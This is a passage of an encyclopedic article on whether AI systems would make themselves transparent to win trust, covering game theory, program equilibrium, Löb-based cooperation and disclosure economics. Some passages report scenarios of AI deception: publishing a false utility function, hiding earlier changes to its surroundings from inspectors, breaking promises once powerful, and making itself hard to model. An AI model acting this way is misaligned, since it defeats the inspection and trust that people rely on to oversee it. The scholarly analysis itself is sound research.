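# Whether AI systems would make themselves transparent in order to be trusted

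## The claim, and the problem of trust behind it

A small literature within research on advanced AI covers how AI systems might reach agreements with one another or with people when neither side has much reason to believe the other. Several writers in it have argued that such systems would make themselves transparent in order to be trusted. An agent is transparent if others can work out its relevant future behaviour from what they can inspect, and opaque otherwise. It might become transparent by disclosing its code, its goals or other facts about its internal workings, or by modifying its own code or goals until others can read and predict it. The argument comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and its earliest version in this literature dates from 2006.

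### Two agents that cannot see into each other

The usual starting point is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two agents each decide, once and without seeing the other's decision, whether to cooperate or to defect. The payoffs, with A's first, are these:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose A thinks that B will cooperate with probability *p*. Cooperating is then worth 2*p* to A on average, and defecting is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1. Defecting is worth 1 more whatever *p* is, so A does better to defect even if it is nearly certain that B will cooperate. B reasons the same way, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 2 each by cooperating.

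The agents don't have to be selfish for this to happen. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out that the numbers in the table can stand for anything the players care about. Two agents with different charitable aims can face the same table and reach the same outcome.

A and B are trapped because B cannot see into A, so B's choice cannot depend on what A will do, and *p* stays the same whatever A chooses. Suppose instead that B can see how A will choose, and cooperates only if A will. A then gets 2 by cooperating, because B cooperates too, and 1 by defecting, because B also defects, so A does better to cooperate. Here B is a conditional cooperator, an agent that cooperates only with those it expects to cooperate with it. This condition matters as much as B's ability to see A's choice.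 If A could see that B would cooperate regardless, and A were an exploiter (an agent that defects whenever it gains by doing so), A would take the 3 and leave B with nothing. So an agent gains by being readable *as a conditional cooperator*. A separate body of theory, on programs that read each other, covers how two agents can each make their choice depend on the other's without circularity.

### How people manage, and where their methods give out

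People cannot read each other's minds either, yet they trade, partly because they meet again. Suppose that after every round the two players have a probability *d* of playing another, and that each stops cooperating for good once the other has defected. Steady cooperation is worth 2/(1 − *d*). A defector gets 3 now and 1 in every later round, for a total of 3 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Cooperation does at least as well when *d* is one half or more. Reputation extends this reasoning to third parties, since a cheat also loses other future partners. Courts change the payoffs directly. If defecting always brings a fine of more than 1, cooperation is the better choice whatever the other player does. People also have a sense of honour, which Yudkowsky and Soares explain as a shortcut, because a dislike of lying could evolve more easily than a tendency to keep one's word only when one's reputation was at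 stake.

All of these depend on circumstances that AI systems may not share. A one-off deal sets *d* to zero. Even repeated dealings are weak evidence if the stakes climb, as Anni Leskelä (2020) argues in *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a forum post written at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. Most agents would prefer to be honest while little is at stake, whatever they mean to do later. In a contest where one side might eliminate the rest, the number of future meetings also falls as the prize grows. A commenter replied that the parties can also use early dealings to arrange for the outcome to depend on many small decisions instead of a few large ones. That seems right if the parties foresee the problem and the prize can be divided.

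Reputation depends on linking past behavior to a particular agent. In *The Superintelligent Will*, a paper on what very capable artificial agents would be motivated to do, Bostrom (2012) observes that software agents could copy themselves exactly, swap memories and download skills, so that a population of them might look more like a "functional soup" than a society of persons. Bostrom is discussing goals and what it means for them to persist, but reputation also becomes less reliable under these conditions, because an agent that defects can escape its record by returning under a new name or sending a fresh copy.

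Courts can enforce a promise only if they have power over both parties. Leskelä compares AI systems that share no legal authority with sovereign states, which struggle to keep the peace even when all of them would prefer it, because no state can reliably bind itself. These states also spend heavily on arms and on watching each other. Yudkowsky and Soares focus on unequal power. European colonisers broke treaties with Native American tribes once the tribes could no longer resist, and they argue that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) would have as little to fear from the people it had made promises to. They also don't expect an AI to keep its word out of a human sense of honour, since a different process shaped it.

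### The claim in steps

The prediction can now be put as a short argument.

1. Some deals are worth making only with a partner one can trust, so an agent that others do not trust loses them.
2. Where repetition, reputation and courts are missing, inspection can supply the trust: a partner who can work out what an agent will do has no need to take its word.
3. An agent that wants the deals therefore has a reason to let others inspect it, and, if they could not read what they saw or would not like it, a reason to change itself.

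The agent's reason for being open is instrumental, meaning that openness is a means to whatever else it wants, so the agent need not be kind. An agent that cared only about computing digits of pi would have the same reason as long as it needed somebody else's computers. Bostrom argues that an agent might miss good deals because partners doubt that it will do its part, so it might adopt honouring its earlier commitments as a final goal and let others verify that it has adopted that goal.

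A used-car example in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* shows what the second step requires. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is $8,000. The buyer should pay only if the chance that the car works is better than four in five. If the buyer can't tell good cars from bad and dishonest sellers are common, even an honest seller loses the sale. Promises don't help, because dishonest sellers can make the same ones. Yudkowsky and Soares add a seller who deals honestly with mechanics but cheats everyone else, because his only incentive to be honest is the buyer's ability to check the car.

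Yudkowsky and Soares think that humans are in the position of the gullible buyer. Imagine a laboratory negotiating with an AI it has built, while a reckless rival is two months from building another that would destroy both humanity and the first AI. Both parties want a deal, and the AI announces that it has bound itself to share the future once it grows powerful. An AI that was lying, or mistaken about what it would later become, would make the same announcement, and people could not tell the difference. Two superintelligences could tell these cases apart in each other, they argue, and so could trade. If they are right, the argument works much better between AI systems than between AI systems and people, but this conclusion depends on a strong assumption about how little people will ever be able to read AI systems.

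The argument can also fail in other ways. An agent strong enough to take what it wants has little use for deals, and an inspection that a careful deceiver can pass gives no grounds for trust. An agent might also lose more by being open than it gains from the deals. Leskelä describes two substitutes for openness. In one, agents that cannot read each other jointly build and pay for a far more capable arbitrator to judge whether each of them means what it says. In the other, agents vouch for one another along chains of partial trust, where A trusts B because they share many parts and B trusts C because they share a history. The arbitrator would be expensive, and she doubts that the gains from trade would always cover its price. But if such arrangements work, an agent could win trust while staying unreadable to most of its partners.

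### What an agent could reveal

When writers on the subject speak of AI systems "showing their source code", they can mean disclosures that differ a good deal in what a partner learns.

Source code is the set of instructions a programmer writes for a program. Someone who has all of it, knows what data it works on and has enough time can in principle work out what the program will do in any situation. Sharing source code is the fullest disclosure, and it reveals the agent's knowledge and methods as well as its intentions. It is less suited to neural networks, whose behavior depends mostly on learned numbers rather than written instructions.

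An agent could instead reveal only its goals. The literature usually represents these by a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The agent predicts what each action would lead to and takes the action whose predicted outcome has the highest number. Despite the name, a utility function can describe an egoist as well as a utilitarian, who believes that one should bring about the most happiness.

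An agent's goals reveal less about its conduct than one might expect. If its utility function is simply its own row of payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a partner who reads it learns that the agent prefers 3 to 2, which gives the partner little reason to trust it. A conditional cooperator and an exploiter can have exactly the same utility function, because they differ in how they decide, and the function does not include that. In a one-off deal, publishing its goals wins an agent trust only if those goals make keeping a promise the better choice, for instance by counting a broken promise as a loss of more than 1, and only if the partner also has some idea of what the agent believes.

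The least an agent can reveal is a single commitment. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window shows that he will not swerve, and reveals nothing else about himself. Leskelä distinguishes such devices from what she calls commitment ability, an agent's ability to give others a picture of its future behaviour that matches its own. Companies commit themselves by making investments they cannot reverse, and armies by mobilising troops they could not easily recall. In the running example, an agent could give a third party a deposit of more than 1, which it would forfeit if it defected. These devices are easy to verify because they are simple, but their simplicity also prevents them from expressing a complicated contract. A clever agent can also arrange its surroundings so that the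 device fails.

Each of these counts as disclosure as long as the agent doesn't change itself. Disclosure helps an agent that is already both legible and trustworthy. A trustworthy agent gains nothing by publishing code too tangled for others to follow, and an exploiter with clear code would reveal that it exploits. Both could modify themselves instead. The tangled agent can rewrite its code to do the same things in a form that others can follow, which programmers call refactoring. The exploiter has to change what it will do, so it must give up some of what it now wants, or at least change how it pursues it. Bostrom's agent, which takes on a new final goal and then lets others confirm it, modifies itself and discloses the result.

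### Where the prediction came from

The idea of publishing goals appears in J. Storrs Hall's *Ethics for Machines*, an article adapted from a lecture given in Florida on 10 December 2006. Hall was looking for traits that would survive in AI systems as they redesigned themselves over many generations. He pictured an AI as having two parts, as a chess program does: a world model that predicts the results of each action, and a utility function that scores those predictions. The AI can correct its world model by testing it against events, but it has no comparable way to correct its utility function, because that function is its only standard of good and bad. Hall therefore wanted to start machines off with traits that would both keep them decent and help them compete. He thought the capacity to guarantee one's honesty was one of these traits.

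Hall's evidence came from tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, in which small programs played the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other and the better scorers had more descendants in the next round. Cooperative programs came to flourish. Hall concluded that at each stage the strategy that does best is a little nicer than the population around it, while the nicest strategies, put back among the early cheats, "get eaten alive". Nice strategies prosper once they find each other. Axelrod's programs had to do that by playing and sometimes being cheated, but an AI that understood the pattern could skip the trial and error. Hall said the obvious method was "to release the source code to its utility function". The AI would have to reveal only how it felt about what it knew, not the knowledge itself. He expected AI systems that could guarantee their trustworthiness in this way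 to form cooperating communities quickly, without the mutual suspicion that slows people down.

Axelrod's tournaments support a weaker conclusion than Hall drew from them. The players met repeatedly, so reciprocity could sustain cooperation, and none of them published anything. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) raise a more serious problem for arguments like Hall's in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey that appeared online in December 2014. They write that the best strategy in evolutionary terms is to look cooperative when that is useful and act selfishly when one can get away with it. An agent following that strategy would willingly publish a false utility function. They grant that artificial general intelligences, systems at or above the human level across many domains, might come under pressure to make themselves easier to inspect, but they expect the pressure to last only while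 such a system needs others more than others need it.

Hall's machines publish what they already have. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) suggests that a system might also rewrite its goals to bargain and promise better, and Leskelä extends this idea to the system's whole design. She notes that early writers assumed advanced AI would have an elegant structure that similar systems could easily read, but systems that grow out of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) may be as messy and opaque as brains. They might even be worse than humans at making themselves believed, since humans at least share an evolutionary history. But such systems could later understand intelligence well enough to rebuild themselves in a more compact form, partly for efficiency and partly because being believed brings more trade. Early systems that are superhuman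 in most respects but poor at commitment would then be followed by rebuilt successors that can commit firmly.

She offers this as a possibility, with two reservations. A compact design may not be readable. And a partner who inspects the rewritten agent will not easily discover what it did before the rewrite. It might have changed something in its surroundings that will later act on its behalf, while its own code contains nothing suspicious.

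In an older account, agents in conflict instead try to be hard to understand. An abstract on the website of Self-Aware Systems (2009), where the AI researcher Steve Omohundro published his talks, describes them making their structure as complex as they can so that rivals must waste resources on sensing and modelling them. It calls the result "Mutually Assured Distraction". But according to the abstract, this waste on all sides also gives the agents an incentive to find a way to live in peace.

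## What agents that can read each other can agree on

When two conditional cooperators meet, each one's choice depends on the other's, so it isn't obvious that either can reach a decision. Game theorists and logicians have studied this problem in a setting simple enough to have exact answers. Two computer programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, with the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 used above, and each receives the other's complete source code before it chooses. This assumes that the code is genuine, which real agents would have to establish by other means.

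### The program game

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, gave the setting its usual form. Two owners each submit a program. A computer runs both programs, giving each the other's text as input, and each outputs "cooperate" or "defect", which determines the owners' payoffs. A program must always stop and output an action, whatever program it faces. Tennenholtz traces the idea to John von Neumann, who explained in the 1940s that a program is both a list of instructions a machine can carry out and a file it can read. One program can therefore read another's text, or its own, and act on what it reads.

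A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs such that neither owner gains by changing only their own program. Such a stable set of choices is called a Nash equilibrium, and mutual defection is the only one in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. The argument for defecting relied on the chance that B cooperates being fixed, but in the program game an owner who swaps a cooperative program for an exploitative one also changes what the partner's program reads.

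Two programs that ignore their input and defect are still in equilibrium, because if B's program does this, A's owner gets at most 1 with any program. We still need to find a second equilibrium, in which both programs cooperate.

### Cooperating only with an exact copy

Tennenholtz's solution is a program that cooperates if its partner's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both owners submit this program, each gets 2. If one owner submits anything else, the other's program defects and the first owner gets at most 1. The pair is therefore a program equilibrium, and it produces cooperation in a one-off game without reputation, courts or goodwill. Nobody can exploit the program, because it cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces the same design to two papers from the 1980s,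 one by J. V. Howard and one by R. Preston McAfee.

Each program checks only whether the other's text is identical to its own. Identical programs in identical positions act alike, so neither has to predict the other, and the reasoning isn't circular.

The design is fragile. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that the two programs defect against each other if one owner adds a comment, a note for human readers that the computer skips. The same happens if one owner writes in C++ and the other in Python. Barasz and colleagues compare a world of such programs to a war between cliques, each cooperative inside and hostile to all the others. An owner can add a list of approved partners, but then the owner has to judge them beforehand, and the program still can't deal with a stranger. Such partners also give an agent no reason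 to be readable, because they require an exact match, and a text that nobody understands can pass that test as well as a clear one.

### Cooperating on proof

Barasz and colleagues designed a program called FairBot that can assess unfamiliar partners. It cooperates if it can prove that its partner will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. FairBot can search proofs of any length, so no physical machine could run it. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) study a version that limits proof length, which they call DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It checks strings of up to *k* characters for a valid proof that the partner will cooperate with DUPOC. It cooperates if it finds one, and defects if it has checked every string without finding one.

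A proof here is a chain of steps in a fixed formal system, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can encode programs and proofs as numbers, so a system about numbers can also express statements about what a program will output and what the system itself can prove.

It is easy to work out what DUPOC does with simple partners. If the partner always cooperates, there is a short proof of this, and DUPOC cooperates as long as its budget is reasonable. If the partner always defects, no such proof exists, provided that the proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, so DUPOC defects. Soundness also ensures that DUPOC never cooperates with a partner that defects against it, so its owner never ends up with 0.

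Two DUPOCs, A and B, cooperate with each other if their budget is large enough. This is surprising because each cooperates only after proving that the other will. To prove that B cooperates, A seems to need a proof that B finds a proof that A cooperates, which requires a proof that A finds a proof that B cooperates, and so on. No finite proof could contain all of that, so one would expect both searches to run out and both programs to defect. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, about 95 per cent expected defection after some five minutes of discussion in small groups.

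The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "P is provable", → for "implies", and ⊢ for "the system proves". Löb's theorem is then:

if ⊢ (□P → P), then ⊢ P.

By Löb's theorem, if a formal system can prove that P would be true if it were provable, then it can prove P. So a system can't in general prove that its provable statements are true, though one would hope they are. It can do so only for statements that it can prove outright.

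The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Suppose the system proves □P → P. Logicians can construct a sentence Ψ that is equivalent, within the system, to "if Ψ is provable, then P". Now assume that Ψ is provable. The system can then also prove *that* Ψ is provable, because checking a proof is mechanical. From these two facts it can prove P. By the premise, if P is provable, P is true. So if Ψ is provable, then P. This conclusion is equivalent to Ψ, and we have proved it using only the premise. Ψ is therefore provable, and P follows.

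To apply the theorem, let P be "A cooperates with B" and Q be "B cooperates with A".

1. A cooperates if it finds a proof that B will, and B does likewise. So □Q → P and □P → Q.
2. It follows that if P and Q are each provable, both are true: (□P and □Q) → (P and Q).
3. A proof of "P and Q" yields a proof of each half: □(P and Q) → (□P and □Q).
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give □(P and Q) → (P and Q).
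5. Step 4 is the premise of Löb's theorem, with "P and Q" as the statement. So the system proves "P and Q".

Since a proof that both cooperate exists, each program's search finds it, and both cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev, who proved it in an unpublished draft. The proof avoids the regress because it doesn't follow either search step by step and uses only the fact that each program would act on a proof of cooperation if it found one. Predicting mutual defection doesn't cause it in this way, though it may at first seem equally consistent, because DUPOC defects only when it fails to find a proof of cooperation.

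The derivation above allows proofs of any length. Critch showed that programs can still cooperate when proof length is limited. Roughly, suppose the system can prove that, for every *k*, a statement about programs with a budget of *k* characters is true if it has a proof of at most *f*(*k*) characters, where *f*(*k*) grows sufficiently faster than log *k*. Then the system can prove the statement for every *k* above some threshold. The logarithm appears because such a proof has to include the number *k*, which takes about log *k* characters to write. A budget of *k* characters has ample room for that once *k* is large enough.

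Unlike copy-matching programs, the two parties can use different programming languages, budgets and even formal systems, as long as those formal systems have enough in common. They also don't need to be certain that the other will cooperate. Critch and colleagues describe a variant that looks for a proof that its partner will cooperate with probability at least *q* and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability *q*. When two of these have large budgets, the probability that both cooperate is at least 2*q* − 1, which is 0.9 when *q* is 0.95.

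It is less clear that such programs could run in practice. The theorems show that a sufficient budget exists but do not calculate it, and the time needed to search all strings in alphabetical order grows exponentially with the length of the proof. A search that tried likely proofs first could be far quicker. Critch and colleagues note that if the proof of mutual cooperation were the first string on the list, both programs would finish in a tiny fraction of a second. They conjecture that two DUPOCs with a well-directed search could run on an ordinary computer, but leave this as an open problem.

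### Cooperating by simulation

An agent could also learn what its partner will do by running the partner's program. But if A begins by running B, and B begins by running A, neither ever finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this problem with a program that, with some small probability *e*, cooperates without running its partner's program. Otherwise it runs its partner's program against itself and does whatever that program does.

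Suppose two such programs meet, with *e* = 0.05. A's program usually starts a run of B's, which usually starts a run of A's, and so on, but each run has a one in twenty chance of cooperating immediately instead. The chain therefore ends after 1/*e* = 20 runs on average. The last run cooperates and each earlier run copies the one it started, so both programs cooperate and both owners get 2.

A program that always defects does worse. With probability *e*, Oesterheld's program cooperates outright and the defector gets 3. Otherwise, Oesterheld's program simulates the defector and defects in response, so the defector gets 1. On average the defector earns 3*e* + (1 − *e*) = 1 + 2*e*, which is 1.10 when *e* is 0.05, instead of the 2 it would get by cooperating. Defecting only some of the time doesn't help. A program that cooperates with probability *r* earns 1 + 2*e* + *r*(1 − 2*e*) on average.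 When *e* is below one half, this is highest at *r* = 1, where it equals 2, so two copies of Oesterheld's program are in equilibrium. A smaller *e* lowers a defector's payoff but takes more computing. At *e* = 0.01, a defector earns only 1.02, and the chain of simulations is 100 runs long on average.

Oesterheld likens the program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that starts by cooperating and then copies its partner's previous move. The nested runs take the place of earlier rounds. He also shows how to turn strategies for other repeated games into programs for the one-off version, so some of what makes repeated dealings work also applies to agents that meet only once.

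With *e* = 0.05 and a large proof budget, the three programs earn the following against four kinds of partner:

| | Exact copy | Copy with a changed comment | Plain defector | Unconditional cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Copy-matching program** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **DUPOC** | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| **Oesterheld's program** | 2 | 2 | 0.95 | 2 |

Oesterheld's program gives up a little safety because it sometimes cooperates with a defector. But it doesn't need formal logic, and it treats any two partners that act alike the same, which Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer count as an advantage of simulation in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*.

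Barasz and colleagues regard a payoff of 2 against an unconditional cooperator as a missed opportunity, because defecting would have earned 3. They designed a stricter program, PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that its partner will cooperate with it and that its partner would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot defects against an unconditional cooperator and earns the 3, but it still cooperates with FairBot and with itself. An agent that expects to meet programs like this benefits from showing that its cooperation is conditional.

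### Many stable outcomes, some of them bad

Tennenholtz also proved a much more general result. In any game, if a plan gives each player at least as much as the others could limit him to by all turning against him, some program equilibrium carries out that plan. Game theorists call such results folk theorems, after a similar one for repeated games that many of them knew before anyone published it.

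The construction extends the copy-matching program. Every owner submits the same text, which contains the plan and a punishment for each player. If all the texts match, each program plays its part. If one player's text differs, the others punish that player. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the punishment is to defect, which limits the other player's payoff to 1, so any plan that gives both players at least 1 can be stable.

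Some of these plans are lopsided. If A always cooperates and B cooperates 60 per cent of the time, A gets 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 on average and B gets 2 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.4 = 2.4. A's owner still has no reason to leave the plan, because he gets at most 1 if he submits anything else. In games where the players would have done well without reading each other, the theorem shows that worse outcomes can also be stable, because the punishment for leaving a bad plan can be worse than the plan. Mutual transparency thus makes good agreements possible, but the parties still have to settle on one, and nothing in the theorem makes a fair one more likely.

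Simulated competition gives some reason for optimism about which outcome would emerge. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) works out all the equilibria between eight programs, including DUPOC, for slightly different payoffs. The equilibria fall into three groups: both sides always cooperate, both always defect, or both cooperate with probability 11/18. The researchers then simulated populations in which programs that earned more than average became more common. Every population they tried ended in full cooperation, as did 97.5 per cent of those drawn from a larger set of ten programs. These collections are small and hand-picked, and the researchers acknowledge that the results depend on which programs they include.

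### Outcomes that are hard to foresee

DUPOC has a mirror image, which Critch and colleagues call CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection". CUPOD looks for a proof that its partner will defect, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. Two CUPODs with large budgets defect against each other, even though CUPOD seems kinder than DUPOC because it never takes advantage of a partner that cooperates. The five-step derivation also works with "defect" in place of "cooperate", so the self-fulfilling prediction in this case is mutual defection.

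With a very small budget, two CUPODs do cooperate, because neither can prove anything. At ten characters, CUPOD cooperates even with a program that always defects, because it has no room to write down the proof. Two CUPODs can therefore cooperate until they have enough budget to analyse each other. Critch and colleagues think that organisations that cooperate mainly because neither knows what the other is doing could similarly stop cooperating once they can see each other's inner workings. They suggest that an organisation about to reveal its inner workings should first adopt policies more like DUPOC's. Two organisations that had both done so could exchange inspection records and sign a statement predicting that they will cooperate. The statement would need no enforcement, because each organisation's own policy is to cooperate once it knows that the other will.

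Critch and colleagues could not prove what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD, but conjectured that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates when budgets are large. Each program is the other with the two actions swapped, but the symmetry isn't exact because the letters standing for the actions are not swapped inside the proof system. Duclaux and colleagues built a proof system in which the symmetry is exact. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout any valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The two programs' searches therefore succeed together or fail together, and either way the programs take opposite actions. Since DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, it must defect and get 3, while CUPOD cooperates and gets 0, whatever the budget. The researchers confirmed the result with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The result holds for their proof system, but other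 systems may lack the exact symmetry.

In this match, CUPOD cooperates and DUPOC defects, but neither program can find a proof of the other's move within its budget.

Experts can go wrong on simpler cases than this. Critch and colleagues describe a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my partner will defect". As an easy exercise, they ask how it behaves towards a partner that always cooperates, and they give mutual cooperation as the answer. Duclaux and colleagues proved that, with a large budget for its proof search, this program defects against everyone. An "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false, so a proof that the program defects would also prove the statement it is searching for, and would make it defect. By Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists.

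All of these programs are only a few lines long, and their code was public. Even so, the outcome of the match between DUPOC and CUPOD remained an open problem from 2022 to 2026, so disclosing an agent's entire code may not be enough for others to work out what it will do.

### The gain from being easy to prove things about

CUPOD cooperated with DUPOC but got 0 because no proof of its cooperation was short enough. Critch and colleagues see in this a general incentive for agents to make their cooperation easy to verify. DUPOC cooperates only when it can prove within its proof budget that the other agent will cooperate, so it defects against a cooperator made of "spaghetti code" (code too tangled to analyse efficiently), just as it would against a defector. In the running example, the tangled cooperator gets 0, less than it would have got by defecting, but it would get 2 if it could make its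 cooperation provable.

Sometimes a small change could be enough. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that cooperates with every partner except CUPOD. It searches for a proof that its partner's text is the same as CUPOD's, and cooperates if the search fails. Against DUPOC the search fails, so the program cooperates. But to establish this, DUPOC has to prove that a search as long as its own fails, and whether such a proof fits within its budget depends on an unsolved problem in logic about how briefly a formal system can prove its own consistency up to a given length. The owner could avoid the problem by having the program compare the texts directly. Given a large budget, the program would treat every partner as before, and the proof that it cooperates with DUPOC would be short. This refactoring could raise the owner's payoff from 0 to 2.

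A cooperator could also find the proof itself and send it to its partner along with its code. This would save the partner time, because finding a proof by blind search takes exponentially long, while checking one takes time roughly in proportion to its length. The partner wouldn't need to trust the sender, because in a sound system a false claim has no valid proof.

An agent's incentive to make its code clear depends on how its partners decide whether to cooperate. A partner that simulates has to run the agent's code but needn't understand it, so tangled code does the agent no harm as long as it runs quickly enough. A partner that searches for proofs might enlarge its own search budget to handle tangled code, and then the partner does the extra work. The incentive also depends on the agent's own conduct. A plain defector gets 1 from DUPOC however clear its code is, and can gain only by changing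 what it does. Likewise, an unconditional cooperator gets 0 from PrudentBot however clear its code is, because it would cooperate even with a plain defector.

Where partners do behave like DUPOC, an agent has an incentive to reward provable cooperation as well as to cooperate, because DUPOC also cooperates with programs that reward provable cooperation. Critch and colleagues can imagine this incentive having a powerful effect on a population that contains some DUPOCs. They leave as an open problem what conditions would cause such a population to evolve until all its members rewarded provable cooperation.

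## Why silence can count against an agent that does not disclose

DUPOC defects whenever its search for a proof fails, so an agent that hides its code fares no better with it than a plain defector. A partner that acts on probabilities has to decide what to infer from an agent's silence. In 1981, two economists studied this problem for sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do. They concluded that buyers should often assume the worst of a seller who keeps quiet, and that sellers will therefore reveal what they know. The theory assumes that the quality of the goods is fixed, so it applies to agents that can reveal what they are but cannot change it.

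### Why a seller reveals everything

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a monopolist who sells boxes of apples. Buyers know that each box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller knows the exact number. He can say as much or as little as he likes, but he cannot lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards and hold him to a guarantee. If he says that a box contains at least six, buyers should conclude that it contains exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they should conclude that the box is empty.

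A seller can always state his exact quality and receive what it is worth to buyers, so he will never make a vaguer statement that brings in less. If sellers of two different qualities made the same vague statement, buyers could not tell them apart and would pay a price somewhere between the two values. The better seller would then get less than his goods were worth, so he would do better to state his quality exactly. Sellers of different qualities therefore never make the same statement, and buyers can work out a seller's quality from whatever he says.

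Grossman chose a hard case, a seller with no competitors whose buyers have never dealt with him before and never will again. His result therefore doesn't depend on repeated dealings or reputation, both of which may be missing between AI systems. It does require somebody to enforce the guarantee, or a technical way to check what an agent shows.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion about a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product and can report or conceal each one but cannot misreport any. If reporting costs nothing and the buyer can detect that he is withholding something, she assumes that it is very unfavourable, and his best reply is to disclose everything. This ability to detect withholding matters a good deal for software. An agent might show a partner one harmless component and withhold another, and the partner would have no reason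 to suspect this unless it knew what a complete disclosure contained.

### Five agents

Suppose five agents have reliabilities of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, where reliability is the probability that an agent will do its part in a deal. Partners know these five values but not which agent has which. They pay each agent an amount equal to its expected reliability, given what it has shown them. Any agent can prove its reliability for free, and it does so if that would raise its pay.

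| Round | Agents still silent | What silence pays | Who now discloses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 and 1 |
| 2 | 0, 0.25, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0, 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | nobody |

At first, partners value every agent at the average, 0.5. The two best agents are worth more than that, so they disclose, which lowers the average of the agents still silent to 0.25. The middle agent had no reason to disclose when silence got it 0.5, but now it does, so it discloses too. After round 3 only the worst agent is silent, and partners know it is the worst even though it has disclosed nothing. Economists call this process unravelling.

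The five agents earn a total of 2.5 both before the process starts and after it ends, so disclosure here only moves money from the less reliable agents to the more reliable ones. Disclosure raises the total when it leads to a deal that would not otherwise have happened, as when two agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma get 2 each instead of 1.

### When disclosure is costly or proves nothing

Now suppose that proving its reliability lowers an agent's payoff by 0.3. At first, each agent gets 0.5 by staying silent. The fully reliable agent would get 0.7 by disclosing, so it discloses, while the agent at 0.75 would get only 0.45 and stays silent. But the four silent agents now average 0.375, which is less than 0.45, so the agent at 0.75 discloses too. The remaining three average 0.25. The most reliable of them would get only 0.2 by disclosing, so the process stops there, and all three stay silent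 and get 0.25 each.

In 1983, Robert Verrecchia, who studied what companies tell investors, published the standard analysis of disclosure that has a cost. In this case, agents disclose good news and withhold bad news, so silence no longer identifies the worst agent. In the example, observers can't distinguish the agent at 0.5 from the one that never does its part.

The stopping point also depends on what partners expect. If they came to expect the agent at 0.5 to disclose, they would give silent agents only 0.125, the average of the two remaining agents. The agent at 0.5 would then disclose, because keeping 0.2 is better than getting 0.125, so a stigma on silence can sustain itself once it exists. All three agents would be worse off than before, and no other agent would be better off.

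Disclosure may be burdensome for an agent for many reasons, and some of the burden can fall on the partner. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who wants to explain his contribution to the study of ulcers, which a patient might need four years of medical school to follow. The doctor could say instead that he is the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is easy to say but hard for anyone to check. An agent with honest but very complicated code faces the same choice. *Unraveling Privacy* (Peppet 2011), a law-review article about personal data, describes a study of eBay car auctions which found that sellers disclose less where disclosure costs more. Photographs of a car's exterior cost little to post and the buyer can check them on delivery, so sellers post them, and buyers suspect a seller who posts none.

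If partners cannot verify a disclosure, they learn nothing from it or from silence. Grossman shows that a warranty can sometimes take the place of disclosure. A buyer can't easily verify how well a manufacturer built a car, but anyone can see whether it breaks down, so buyers assume the worst of a seller who offers less than a full warranty. In the five-agent example, suppose an agent with reliability *r* takes a payment of 1 upfront and promises a full refund if it fails. On average it keeps 1 − (1 − *r*) = *r*, which is what it would have earned by proving its reliability for free, and nobody has to read its code. But the partner must be able to recognise a failure and get its money back, which may be hard if the agent has grown powerful in the meantime. Grossman's result also assumes that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the seller's quality, but a deal can fail through bad luck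 or the partner's own conduct.

### When an agent may be unable to disclose

Silence counts less against an agent if its partners think it may have nothing to show. In 1985 Ronald Dye, another accounting researcher, analysed managers who might or might not have received any information. An investor who hears nothing from such a manager cannot tell whether the manager is hiding bad news or has no news. A manager with no news cannot easily clear himself, because, as Peppet notes, ignorance is very hard to prove. Silence may also count less if the audience does not realise that the information exists. Restaurants seldom published their health reports before the law required it, apparently because customers did not know the reports existed.

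The five-agent example can show how strong this effect is. Suppose there are now many agents, with equal numbers at each level of reliability. Disclosure is free again, but only some agents at each level can disclose. Partners know how many can, but they can't tell which of the silent agents are able to.

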